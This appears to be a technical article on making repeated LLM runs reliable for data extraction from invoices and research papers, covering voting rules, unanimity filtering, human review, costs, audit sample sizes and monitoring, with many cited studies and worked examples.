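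Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. To measure how differently each pair of models constructed its text, they compressed pairs of answers together. If two answers share many patterns, the compressed file is only a little larger than it would be for one answer alone. They then removed the part of the difference that came from how often each character appeared.

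Tieman and Markou tested the measure on ten other benchmarks, with five runs per model. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose text was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose text differed most. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. Even the most different pairs therefore shared more errors, on average, than chance would produce. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote.

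A team with some labelled documents can measure c directly by running both setups on them, taking the fields that the first setup consistently gets wrong, and counting how often the second returns the same wrong value. The number of false alarms is the number of fields that only the second setup gets wrong.

### Whether JSON makes models more alike

The output format may reduce the variety between models. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 31 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree," to 44 models. Each model answered in plain text and again in JSON, four times per prompt. When the prompt was to pick a word, the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies in plain text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

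Asking for JSON caused most of the narrowing, and enforcing a schema added little. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer was the same with and without JSON, so JSON mainly made popular answers more popular. XML had a similar effect, while YAML and CSV had no significant effect across the whole set of prompts. Different models' answers became more alike, but repeated answers from the same model stayed almost as varied as before.

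The study tested free choices rather than extraction. Parikh argues that less variety does no harm when a field has one correct value, since all models should return it. But comparing two models misses an error when both return the same wrong value, and the study couldn't measure how often this happens because its questions had no wrong answers. If JSON also pushes models towards the same plausible guess when an invoice is unclear, the comparison would miss more errors. A team could test this by extracting the same labelled invoices in JSON and in plain text, then comparing how often two models make the same mistake in each format.

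## Discarding, voting on or reviewing outputs that disagree

When runs disagree about a field, a pipeline can leave the field empty, pick one of the values, query the model again or send it to a person for review. The choice affects accuracy, coverage and cost. Discarding values can also distort statistics calculated from the data.

### Rules for accepting a value

Suppose three runs give the paper supplier's total as 4,870.00, then 4,810.00, then 4,870.00. The unanimity rule rejects the field, and a majority vote stores 4,870.00. To save calls, a pipeline can start with two runs and add a third only if the first two differ. This gives the same result as a majority of three, because two matching values decide the vote. Under a lead rule, runs continue until one value is k votes ahead of every other. If k is 2, the score of 2–1 isn't enough, so the pipeline does another run.

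The archive of 1,000 fields, in which 20 are always wrong and 40 are right 80% of the time, allows a direct comparison. The last row assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake:

| Rule | Fields kept | Wrong values kept | Error rate | Model answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1,000 | 28.0 | 2.8% | 1,000 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 24.2 | 2.4% | 3,000 |
| Two runs, and a third if they differ | 1,000 | 24.2 | 2.4% | 2,013 |
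| Lead of two votes | 1,000 | 22.4 | 2.2% | 2,038 |
| Lead of three votes | 1,000 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 3,074 |
| Unanimity of three | 981 | 20.3 | 2.1% | 3,000 |
| Unanimity of three, person settles the rest | 1,000 | 20.3 | 2.0% | 3,000 and 19 reviews |

Requiring unanimity drops 19 fields, which discards about 15 correct majority values to remove about four wrong ones. Sampling until one value leads by three votes is nearly as accurate and keeps every field, because it requests extra answers only for unstable fields. However, one call usually returns a whole record, so a single disputed field can force a new run for all the others, and the savings are smaller than the last column shows.

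Voting helps only when the right value is the most likely one. If a run is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong value, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. An even number of runs is inefficient. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that if a field has two possible answers and ties are broken at random, four runs are no more accurate than three, and two are no more accurate than one.

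Two runs are enough to estimate how much a third could add. For a field that is right with probability p and otherwise takes one wrong value, the two quantities are:

chance that two runs disagree = 2p(1 − p)

gain from a majority of three = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A majority vote over three runs can raise accuracy by at most half the rate at which two runs disagree. If two runs disagree on 4% of fields, the vote can add at most two percentage points.

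Some pipelines apply several rules in turn. In *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms* (2026), three models classified abstracts, and any label that at least two of them chose became final. If all three differed on an abstract's stance, one of the models read the three labels and the reasons for them, then chose the final label. That model had already voted, so its decision was not an independent opinion. Three-way splits over a study's design stayed unresolved.

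### The price of discarding

In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, Khan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract 23 variables from publications on prostate cancer trials, then compared their answers. On the test publications, the models agreed on 342 of 391 values, and 94% of those were right. On the other 49, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

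These figures give each model's accuracy over all 391 values:

GPT-4 Turbo: (0.94 × 342 + 0.41 × 49) / 391 = 87%

Claude 3 Opus: (0.94 × 342 + 0.50 × 49) / 391 = 88%

Discarding the disputed values raises accuracy from 87–88% to 94% but loses an eighth of the data. Compared with using Claude alone, it removes one correct value for every incorrect one.

Khan and colleagues then tried to rescue the disputed values. They showed each model the other's answer along with the source and asked it to check. The models came to agree on 25 of the 49, and 76% of these newly agreed values were right. This table compares the options, again assuming a perfect reviewer:

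| Policy | Values kept | Wrong values kept | Accuracy of kept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 391 | 49 | 87% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 391 | 45 | 88% |
| Keep values agreed at first | 342 | 21 | 94% |
| Also keep values agreed after critique | 367 | 27 | 93% |
| Keep values agreed at first, person settles the rest | 391 | 21 | 95% |

After the critique, the models agreed on 25 values they had previously disputed, of which 19 were right and six were wrong. This 24% error rate is four times that of the values they agreed on from the start. The disputed fields were harder, and a model that has seen the other's answer may simply adopt it. A pipeline that accepts such values should label them separately. On the 24 values still in dispute, GPT-4 Turbo was right 18% of the time and Claude 45%, so these are good candidates for human review.

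### Voting compared with filtering

In a test of question-answering agents, voting did much less for accuracy than dropping the disputed questions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required searching through several passages. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and Mehta drew smaller sets of runs from these to simulate both rules:

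| Model | One run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early wrong steps, such as a bad search, which commit the agent to a wrong answer and tend to recur across runs. About 61% of Claude's errors were consistent across runs, compared with 25% of Llama's, and Llama gained the most from voting.

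The much higher accuracy after filtering applies only to the questions that remain. From the table, the majority answer was correct for 62% to 73% of the dropped questions, depending on the model. For Gemini, it was correct for 70% of the dropped questions and 73.4% of the kept ones, so the filter discarded a third of the questions for almost no gain in accuracy.

### Lowering the threshold

With more than three runs or models, a pipeline can accept a value that most but not all of them share. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, extract 22 variables from each of 91 articles on AI for brain imaging. All four models agreed on 45.6% of the items, and 14.2% of those unanimous values did not match the reference. Accepting values shared by at least three models raised coverage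 to 62.2% and the error rate to 23.0%.

The added values were worse than the rise in the overall error rate from 14.2% to 23.0% suggests. Of the 330 items on which exactly three models agreed, only 52.7% matched the reference. For a team considering a lower threshold, the error rate of the values it would add is more useful than the overall rate, which mixes them with the better values it already accepts.

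Some of the values counted as wrong differed from the correct answer only in wording. When reviewers also accepted answers with the same meaning, the error rate of the unanimous values fell to 4.7%, and the three-to-one values were right 72.7% of the time.

Field complexity mattered even more. Unanimous values matched the reference 96.6% of the time for simple fields, 73.2% for fields of medium complexity and 38.1% for complex ones. Using one threshold for every field would therefore mean accepting many wrong values in complex fields or sending many correct values in simple fields to a reviewer.

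*Beyond human gold standards* combined models to extract sample sizes and classify drug studies from abstracts. Stricter agreement thresholds brought accuracy close to 100%, but fewer abstracts met them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models on several benchmarks. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on the MATH-500 problems but only 76.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

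### Sending disagreements to a person

A reviewer can recover right values that discarding or voting would lose, because a vote often fails even when one of the runs was right. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), the most common answer was wrong in 2–46% of the 16-sample groups that contained at least one right answer, depending on the model and the test. For Llama-3-70B on a set of maths problems, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 1,024 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 80.0% to 95.2%, but voting accuracy stayed near 60%.

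Reviewers should therefore see every value that the runs returned, with its place in the document. In Sanlier and colleagues' test, all four models gave different answers on 345 items, but at least one answer had the right meaning on 332 of them. For Khan and colleagues' disputed values, one of the two candidates was right 91% of the time, assuming that at most one model was right on each.

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* compares voting with human review. Five copies of a DeepSeek model, each given a different role in its prompt, decided which of about 2,240 cancer trials met the criteria for a review. When a majority vote settled the remaining disagreements, accuracy was 97.5%, and people examined only the 13 or so trials that the copies had marked "maybe". When people also settled the disagreements, accuracy was 99.2%, and they examined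 150 trials. The extra 137 reviews corrected about 38 decisions. Accuracy improved less with two other models.

The same project tested its High, Medium and Low confidence labels on 804 extracted results. Only unanimous results can be High. If the extraction rounds differ, the label is Medium when at least half of them match. It is Low when fewer match or when the evidence is missing or unclear:

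| Label | Results | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 | 90.4% |
| Medium | 29 | 12 | 41.4% |
| Low | 34 | 8 | 23.5% |

The labels separate good results from bad ones well, but most of the errors are in results labelled High. Reviewing all 63 Medium and Low results would fix 43 errors and leave 71. Agreement is also weaker evidence here than it would be between independent extractions, because the extraction agent re-reads the source to correct its earlier values instead of starting afresh. The project therefore flags High results with risky sources, such as a blurred figure or several versions of the same publication. Human reviewers caught another 50 errors in these, which brought the total to 783 correct results out of 804, or 97.4%.

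Deferring uncertain cases helped much less in a study of prescriptions. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of 626 medications taken by 92 emergency patients might be unnecessary. The model first decided whether any criterion on an expert-approved list concerned the drug, then whether that criterion applied to the patient. It answered five times at a temperature of 0.8. The system weighted each answer by the model's stated confidence and deferred the decisions where the winning answer had the smallest share of the weighted vote.

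The F1 score ranged only from 0.85 to 0.88 for the first decision and from 0.62 to 0.73 for the second, depending on how many cases the system deferred. Socrates and colleagues blame overconfidence, and note that the winning share never fell below about 54%. Most shares were high, including those of wrong decisions, which is better evidence of overconfidence than the minimum, since the winner of a vote between two answers always has at least half. Over half of the errors came from complicated conditions in the criteria and another 39% from ambiguous cases, such as those with missing information. A model can easily repeat such errors in all five runs.

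### What review costs

Checking a finished record takes less time than typing one. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice pipeline that can run several models on the same document and flag their discrepancies for a person to review. Each review takes about 45 seconds, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. If the pipeline flagged 10% of invoices, review would average 4.5 seconds per invoice across all invoices. Model calls are usually a small part of the cost. Vivekanantha and colleagues paid a total of $3.22 to run two models on eight papers.

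Sanlier and colleagues considered a mixed rule in which the pipeline accepts unanimous values, gives values with a three-to-one split a quick check and sends everything else for full review. They estimated that this would reduce review effort by 59% if a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review, and by 54% if it takes half as long. The difference is small because most of the saving comes from the unanimous values, which nobody checks. These include 129 values that didn't match the reference.

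The right threshold for review depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. In the archive of 1,000 fields, the majority value is wrong on 20% of the fields where three runs differ, so reviewing those fields is worthwhile if a wrong value costs more than five times as much as a review. Unanimous values are wrong 2.1% of the time, so reviewing them is worthwhile only if a wrong value costs more than about 48 times as much as a review.

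Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, put this trade into a formula. A group of n judges accepts an item if at least k of them approve, and the loss is:

loss = (share of good items rejected) + κ × (share of bad items accepted)

The weight κ is the ratio of bad items to good ones, multiplied by the harm of accepting a bad item relative to the harm of rejecting a good one. As κ rises, the best k stays the same or becomes stricter.

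Li and Hai tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 models, which checked facts, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. On their scale, a simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing k according to the costs reduced the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for shared errors between models reduced it to 50.77. Repeated runs of one model made nearly identical errors, so a majority of three runs hardly reduced the loss.

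### Voting over a million steps

Voting can be far more effective when errors are rare and seldom repeat. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a lead rule to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, all of which must be correct.

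A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini produced each move. The call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one, and it returned the move and the new positions. For each step, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with this probability:

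1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Over the whole puzzle, this gives:

| Lead required | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1,049 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote divides the number of wrong steps by about 1,000, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. Most steps needed only three votes.

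The system also discarded any answer that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens, then drew a new one. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%. Long answers were rare, so removing them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding answers did reduce the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong, which is where voting is most likely to fail. A more lenient program that repaired malformed answers left more of these double errors.

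An extraction pipeline can use the same idea, but when the provider enforces a schema, output is almost never malformed, so that warning sign is mostly lost. Unusual length may still be a useful sign.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, every step is small and similar to the others, and a program can compare answers exactly. Errors also rarely coincided. Two runs over the same 10,000 random steps were never wrong on the same step, whereas two runs over the archive of 1,000 fields would both be wrong on about 22. Even so, one step in the puzzle took 18 votes because the model kept proposing wrong moves. If a wrong move had been more likely than the right one at any step, voting would probably have chosen it, and requiring a larger lead would have made this more likely. On the paper supplier's invoice, the wrong date reaches a lead of three votes after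 three runs.

### How discarding biases a dataset

Discarding can distort a dataset even if every remaining value is right. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, 100 of which mention a fall. A model extracts a yes-or-no field for falls, and the pipeline drops every record on which the runs disagree. Notes often describe falls vaguely, so the runs disagree on 20% of the records with a fall but on only 2% of the others:

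| | Fall | No fall | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Dropped | 20 | 18 | |
| Kept | 80 | 882 | 8.3% |

The measured rate falls from 10% to 8.3%, although the pipeline has kept no errors.

A vote might do better here, even though it makes mistakes. If the majority is right on 80% of the disputed records, it misses four falls and reports about four that didn't happen. These errors cancel out, so the measured rate is almost exactly 10%. They wouldn't cancel out if the model tended to answer "no" when in doubt.

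The same bias can affect amounts. If each run has a 1% chance of misreading each digit, three runs will disagree on about 11% of four-digit totals and 19% of seven-digit ones. Dropping the invoices they disagree on would remove a larger share of the large ones and make the company's spending look lower than it is.

Discarding uncertain outputs can also help some groups of documents more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier decline uncertain cases usually raises its average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. Average accuracy doesn't show these gaps, so a team should check coverage and accuracy separately for each hospital, supplier or language.

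To correct for the dropped records, a person can review a random sample of them:

true rate = coverage × (rate among kept records) + (1 − coverage) × (rate among dropped records)

In the hospital example, this is 0.962 × 8.3% + 0.038 × 52.6%, or 10%. The formula assumes that the kept values are right. If some are wrong, the person also has to label a sample of the kept values. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5–10% of the documents. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains how to use such a sample. The human labels alone give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, and replacing the model's labels with them can leave the remaining labels biased. Better methods use the sample to estimate the model's errors and correct the result for the whole archive.

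### Dropping a field or a whole record

Dropping whole records can lose far more data than dropping single fields. Suppose the archive's 1,000 fields are divided into 50 records of 20 fields each, and three runs disagree on about 19 fields. If those fields are spread at random, dropping every record that contains one removes about 16 records, or 320 fields. The loss could be as small as one record if all the disagreements fell in the same record, or as large as 19 if each fell in a different one.

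If a pipeline drops only the disputed field, it should store a marker such as "withheld" rather than null, which already means that the document contains no value. An analyst who can't tell the two apart might count disputed due dates as missing from the invoices. Keeping partial records helps less when an analysis needs several fields, because a record with a gap in any of them is excluded anyway.

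A whole record deserves rejection when the disagreement casts doubt on all of it, for example because one run seems to have read a different invoice in the same file. Fields that depend on each other also need care, because a vote on each one separately can create a record that no run returned:

| | Net amount | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4,000 | 800 | 4,800 |
| Run 2 | 4,000 | 820 | 4,820 |
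| Run 3 | 3,980 | 820 | 4,800 |
| Majority vote | 4,000 | 820 | 4,800 |

The amounts add up in every run but not in the voted result, so a program should repeat its arithmetic checks after voting and send any failing record to a person.

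## Choosing the number of runs and checking the pipeline

The cheapest way to get a majority of three is to add the third run only when the first two differ. If each of 20 fields differs between two runs 2% of the time, independently of the others, the share of records that need a third run is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

The average is then 2.33 calls per record, 22% fewer than always running three times. The saving shrinks as the number of fields per record increases. With 100 fields, 87% of records need the third run and the average is 2.87 calls. Fewer records need the third run if the disagreements cluster in a few records.

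Early stopping saves few runs under the unanimity rule. If the first two runs disagree on a field, a third can't make it unanimous, so the third run is only useful for fields where the first two agree. Nearly every record has some of these, so nearly every record still needs a third run.

### Adaptive stopping rules

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed a general rule for when to stop sampling. After each run, the program counts the votes for the leading answer (v₁) and the runner-up (v₂). It then calculates how likely the leader is to be the more probable of the two:

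confidence = P(θ > 0.5), where θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution

Here θ is the leader's true share of the votes that go to either answer. Before the first vote, the rule treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Sampling stops when the confidence passes 0.95. If all n runs agree, the formula simplifies to 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹, which first passes 0.95 at four runs. Dissenting votes make it stop later:

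| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |

On reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the stopping rule reduced the average number of samples from 40 to 10, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. It doesn't help a pipeline that runs only three times, because it never stops sampling before the fourth run.

For tasks whose outputs had several parts, as a record does, Aggarwal and colleagues calculated a confidence for each part and stopped sampling when the geometric mean passed the threshold. That mean can be high even when one field is doubtful. If five runs agree on 19 fields but split 3–2 on the total, the mean is 0.96 and sampling stops, although the confidence for the total is only 0.66. It is safer to stop when the lowest confidence of any field passes the threshold, and to cap the number of runs because an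 evenly split field may never reach it.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, save more samples by using the model's record on similar questions. With only two possible answers, their rule is the lead rule with a calculated margin:

lead needed = log((1 − δ) / δ) / log(p / (1 − p)), rounded up

Here p is the probability of the more likely answer and δ is the accepted risk of choosing the other one. With δ at 5%, the leading answer needs to be three votes ahead if p is 0.8, two if p is 0.9 and one if p is 0.95. A pipeline could use past invoices to determine that one run is enough for the currency but not for the total.

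In a test on commonsense questions with GPT-4o mini, the version that learned from past questions needed 3.26 samples on average, and Aggarwal and colleagues' rule needed 6.31. Both aimed for 97.5% confidence, and their accuracy was 85.5% and 86.0% respectively. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each answer, which cut the average from 16.0 calls to 6.7 on five reasoning benchmarks, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a rule that can stop after two samples if the model reaches the same answer by reasoning in words and by writing a program.

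Developers should apply the stopping rule themselves if they can. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider controlling the rule could generate extra answers and charge for them while making each one look necessary.

These rules are meant to find the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. On the commonsense questions, that answer was right 87.6% of the time. For the paper supplier's invoice date, Aggarwal and colleagues' rule would stop after four runs and store the due date instead, with 97% confidence.

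### What the runs cost

Providers offer two discounts that suit repeated extraction. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the input and charges less when later runs reuse it. Each run still samples its own output. Batch processing takes longer but halves the price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Writing input to the cache for five minutes costs $0.125 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.01. OpenAI listed the same four prices for GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. The table gives the cost of 200,000 invoices, each with 3,000 input tokens (including the instructions and schema) and 300 output tokens:

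| Runs per invoice | Standard price | With caching | In batches, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90 | – | $45 |
| Two, and a third if they differ (2.33 on average) | $210 | $153 | $105 |
| Three | $270 | $177 | $135 |
| Five | $450 | $249 | $225 |

Caching works only if the other runs begin after the first response has started, so a program that sends all five at once gets no discount. For this model, the input must also have at least 512 tokens. If the runs use different instructions, the document should come first in the prompt, because any change cancels the discount on everything after it.

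Customers can combine the two discounts, but the savings are less predictable. Batches can take more than five minutes, so Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide suggests the one-hour cache, which costs more to write. Three runs would cost $111 if every later run reused the cached input, but $225 if none did. Early stopping also needs two batches in sequence, because the program must compare the first two runs before it requests a third.

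Human review costs far more than these model calls. At $30 an hour, the 45-second invoice review that Gosmar and Zenezini describe costs 37.5 cents, the price of 833 runs of Haiku 5.5. Reviewing a third of the 200,000 invoices would cost about $25,000. With a cheap model, the number of disagreements sent to a person therefore affects the total cost much more than whether the pipeline runs three times or five. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, so one review costs about the same as ten of its runs.

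### Checks that need no extra runs

A program can catch some errors in a single output. The paper supplier's invoice lists copy paper for 3,900 euros and envelopes for 970, which add up to 4,870. A rule that compares this sum with the extracted total would reject a total of 4,810 without a second run.

Other rules apply to one field at a time. The invoice date of 31 February in Goh and Mueller's example fits a schema that accepts any text, but a calendar check rejects it. International bank account numbers (IBANs) contain two check digits. After a fixed conversion of letters to digits, the whole number must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Misreading one digit changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which is never divisible by 97, so the check always catches the error.

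A program can also search the document for each extracted value, after normalising both. This would catch the total of 1530.50 in Goh and Mueller's example, because the invoice shows only $1,530.00, but it would miss the paper supplier's wrong date, which appears on the page. The search has to skip values that the model calculated, and it can't detect an error that OCR introduced before the model received the text.

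A record that fails a rule should go to a person for review rather than be rejected automatically, because some invoices include a discount or delivery charge outside the line items, and some suppliers make arithmetic mistakes. It makes sense to apply the rules after the first run, since a record that fails needs review whether or not a second run produces the same output.

### Auditing accepted values

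Some self-consistent errors pass every rule, and unanimity can't reveal them. The only way to find out how common they are is to have a person compare a random sample of accepted values with the documents. If the true error rate were 0.5%, a sample of n values would contain no errors with probability 0.995ⁿ. The sample has to be large enough to make that unlikely:

0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598

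If an auditor checks about 600 values and finds no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%. The auditor would need to check about 300 values for a limit of 1% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%, again finding no errors.

A good pipeline can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 598 will still contain at least one error 45% of the time. A larger sample can allow for a few errors and support the same claim:

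| Errors allowed | Values to check | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 75% |
| 2 | about 1,260 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before the audit starts. If it checks 598 values, finds an error and then extends the sample, it gives itself a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

The calculation assumes independent values, so the best sample has one value from each of 600 invoices. If each invoice has 20 fields, the sample will contain only about 30 invoice dates, so a team that depends on the dates should audit them separately.

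### Setting the threshold from an audit

An audit can also show how much agreement to require. The auditor draws a separate sample from each level of agreement and calculates an upper limit for its error rate. These are invented results for a pipeline with five runs:

| Runs that agree | Values checked | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
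| 3 | 100 | 25 | 25.0% | 33% |

If a wrong value costs 20 times as much as a review, accepting values without review is worthwhile when fewer than 5% of them are wrong. The unanimous values clearly meet this threshold. Those with four matching runs might, but the upper limit on their error rate is above 5%, so the team should review them or check a larger sample. If the team tests the strictest level first and stops at the first failure, the chance of a false pass stays at 5%, however many levels it tests.

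If the unanimous values themselves fail, the pipeline needs a signal other than agreement to separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Error detection with a statistical guarantee

Chao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Deep Dive*, take such a signal from inside the model. Their system, ReDD, turns a collection of documents into database tables that can answer a particular query. Its error detector, SCAPE, decides which extracted values a person should check:

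1. People, or a panel of stronger models, label 50 extracted entries as right or wrong. Small classifiers learn to predict errors from the hidden states at different layers of the extracting model.
2. They label another 150 entries for calibration. For each entry, the program records how poorly the classifiers' outputs fit the label "right" and how poorly they fit "wrong". Each answer is a list of numbers, one per layer.
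3. The program uses half of the calibration entries to divide the possible lists into regions. It ranks the regions on the other half, putting those where true labels most outnumber false ones first. It then selects regions from the top until they cover a required share of the true labels.
4. For a new value, the program keeps each label whose list falls in a selected region. It accepts the value if "right" is the only label left and otherwise flags it.

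This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to control how often a prediction is wrong. The guarantee is:

P(the true label is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

In the experiments, α was 0.15, so the guarantee was 85%. It holds if the calibration entries and the new values are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Random samples from one archive meet this condition, but invoices from a new supplier may not.

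Chao and colleagues' guarantee does not ensure that a detector catches errors. They introduce it as a statement about wrong values, but the calibration counts right and wrong values together. In one of their datasets, 8.3% of the cells were missing or wrong. A detector that labelled every cell "right" would keep the true label 91.7% of the time, which satisfies the guarantee, but it would catch no errors. To guarantee catching 95% of errors, a conformal method would have to calibrate on wrong values alone, and it would need at least 19 of them. At an 8.3% error rate, 150 labels would include only about 12.

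In practice SCAPE caught most errors. A variant, SCAPE-Hyb, also considers how much the layers' classifiers disagree. These are the shares of cells that were missing or wrong before and after people corrected the flagged values. The agreement column uses repeated sampling to choose which values to check:

| Dataset | No correction | Agreement | SCAPE | SCAPE-Hyb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 6.2% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
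| Bird | 8.3% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Galois | 7.4% | 6.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| FDA (medical device filings) | 9.2% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| CUAD (contracts) | 18.7% | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.1% |

Chao and colleagues claim a fall to below 1%, but none of these results is that low. Agreement and SCAPE-Hyb flagged similar shares of the correct cells (4.9–7.5% and 4.5–7.2%, respectively), but agreement removed far fewer errors. This would be expected if most of the errors recurred across runs. However, the agreement method used one fixed threshold, and a stricter one might have caught more errors.

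Stricter settings of SCAPE-Hyb need more review. On Spider, checking 9.2% of the values brought accuracy to 97.5%, and checking 31% brought it to 99.8%. GPT-5 wrote the documents for Spider and Bird from database rows, so they may be easier than real ones.

SCAPE needs access to hidden states, so it works only with open-weight models or with services that expose them. The experiments also used a new set of 200 labels for each query. Creating those labels is reasonable for a company that extracts the same fields from every invoice, but it is a lot of work for a question that somebody asks once.

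### Monitoring over time

An audit covers the model and documents in use at the time. Providers move aliases to new models and withdraw old versions. Anthropic, for example, has retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own platforms, so even a pipeline that names an exact version will eventually have to switch.

To detect such changes, a team can rerun a fixed set of labelled documents every week with the same prompt and settings. Running 200 invoices five times each costs about 45 cents a week at Haiku 5.5's standard price. For each field, the team should track the agreement rate within each week's runs and the share of documents whose most common value differs from the first week's.

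The agreement rate and the stored values can change independently. If an update leads the model to read invoice_date as the issue date, all five runs may switch from 2 April to 3 March. The agreement rate stays at 100%, but the stored value improves. If an update instead makes the model more erratic, agreement falls while the most common value stays the same for most fields. The pipeline then sends more fields to review, but the accepted values may be as accurate as before. Comparing the changed values with the labels shows whether they are improvements.

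Some values change from week to week even if the model stays the same. In the archive of 1,000 fields, 40 are right only 80% of the time, and the majority value from five runs would differ from one week to the next for about four of these. Running the set twice on the same day shows how much change to expect by chance. Small changes in the model's output can also go undetected. If an update alters the invoice date on 1% of all invoices, a set of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of the affected invoices.

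A fixed set can't detect changes in the incoming documents, such as a supplier's new layout. To detect those, the team can track the agreement rate, the share of null values and the number of failed rules on each supplier's new invoices. These measures wouldn't reveal a new error that repeats across runs and passes the rules, so the team also needs to repeat the random audit, particularly after a change of model, prompt or document type.
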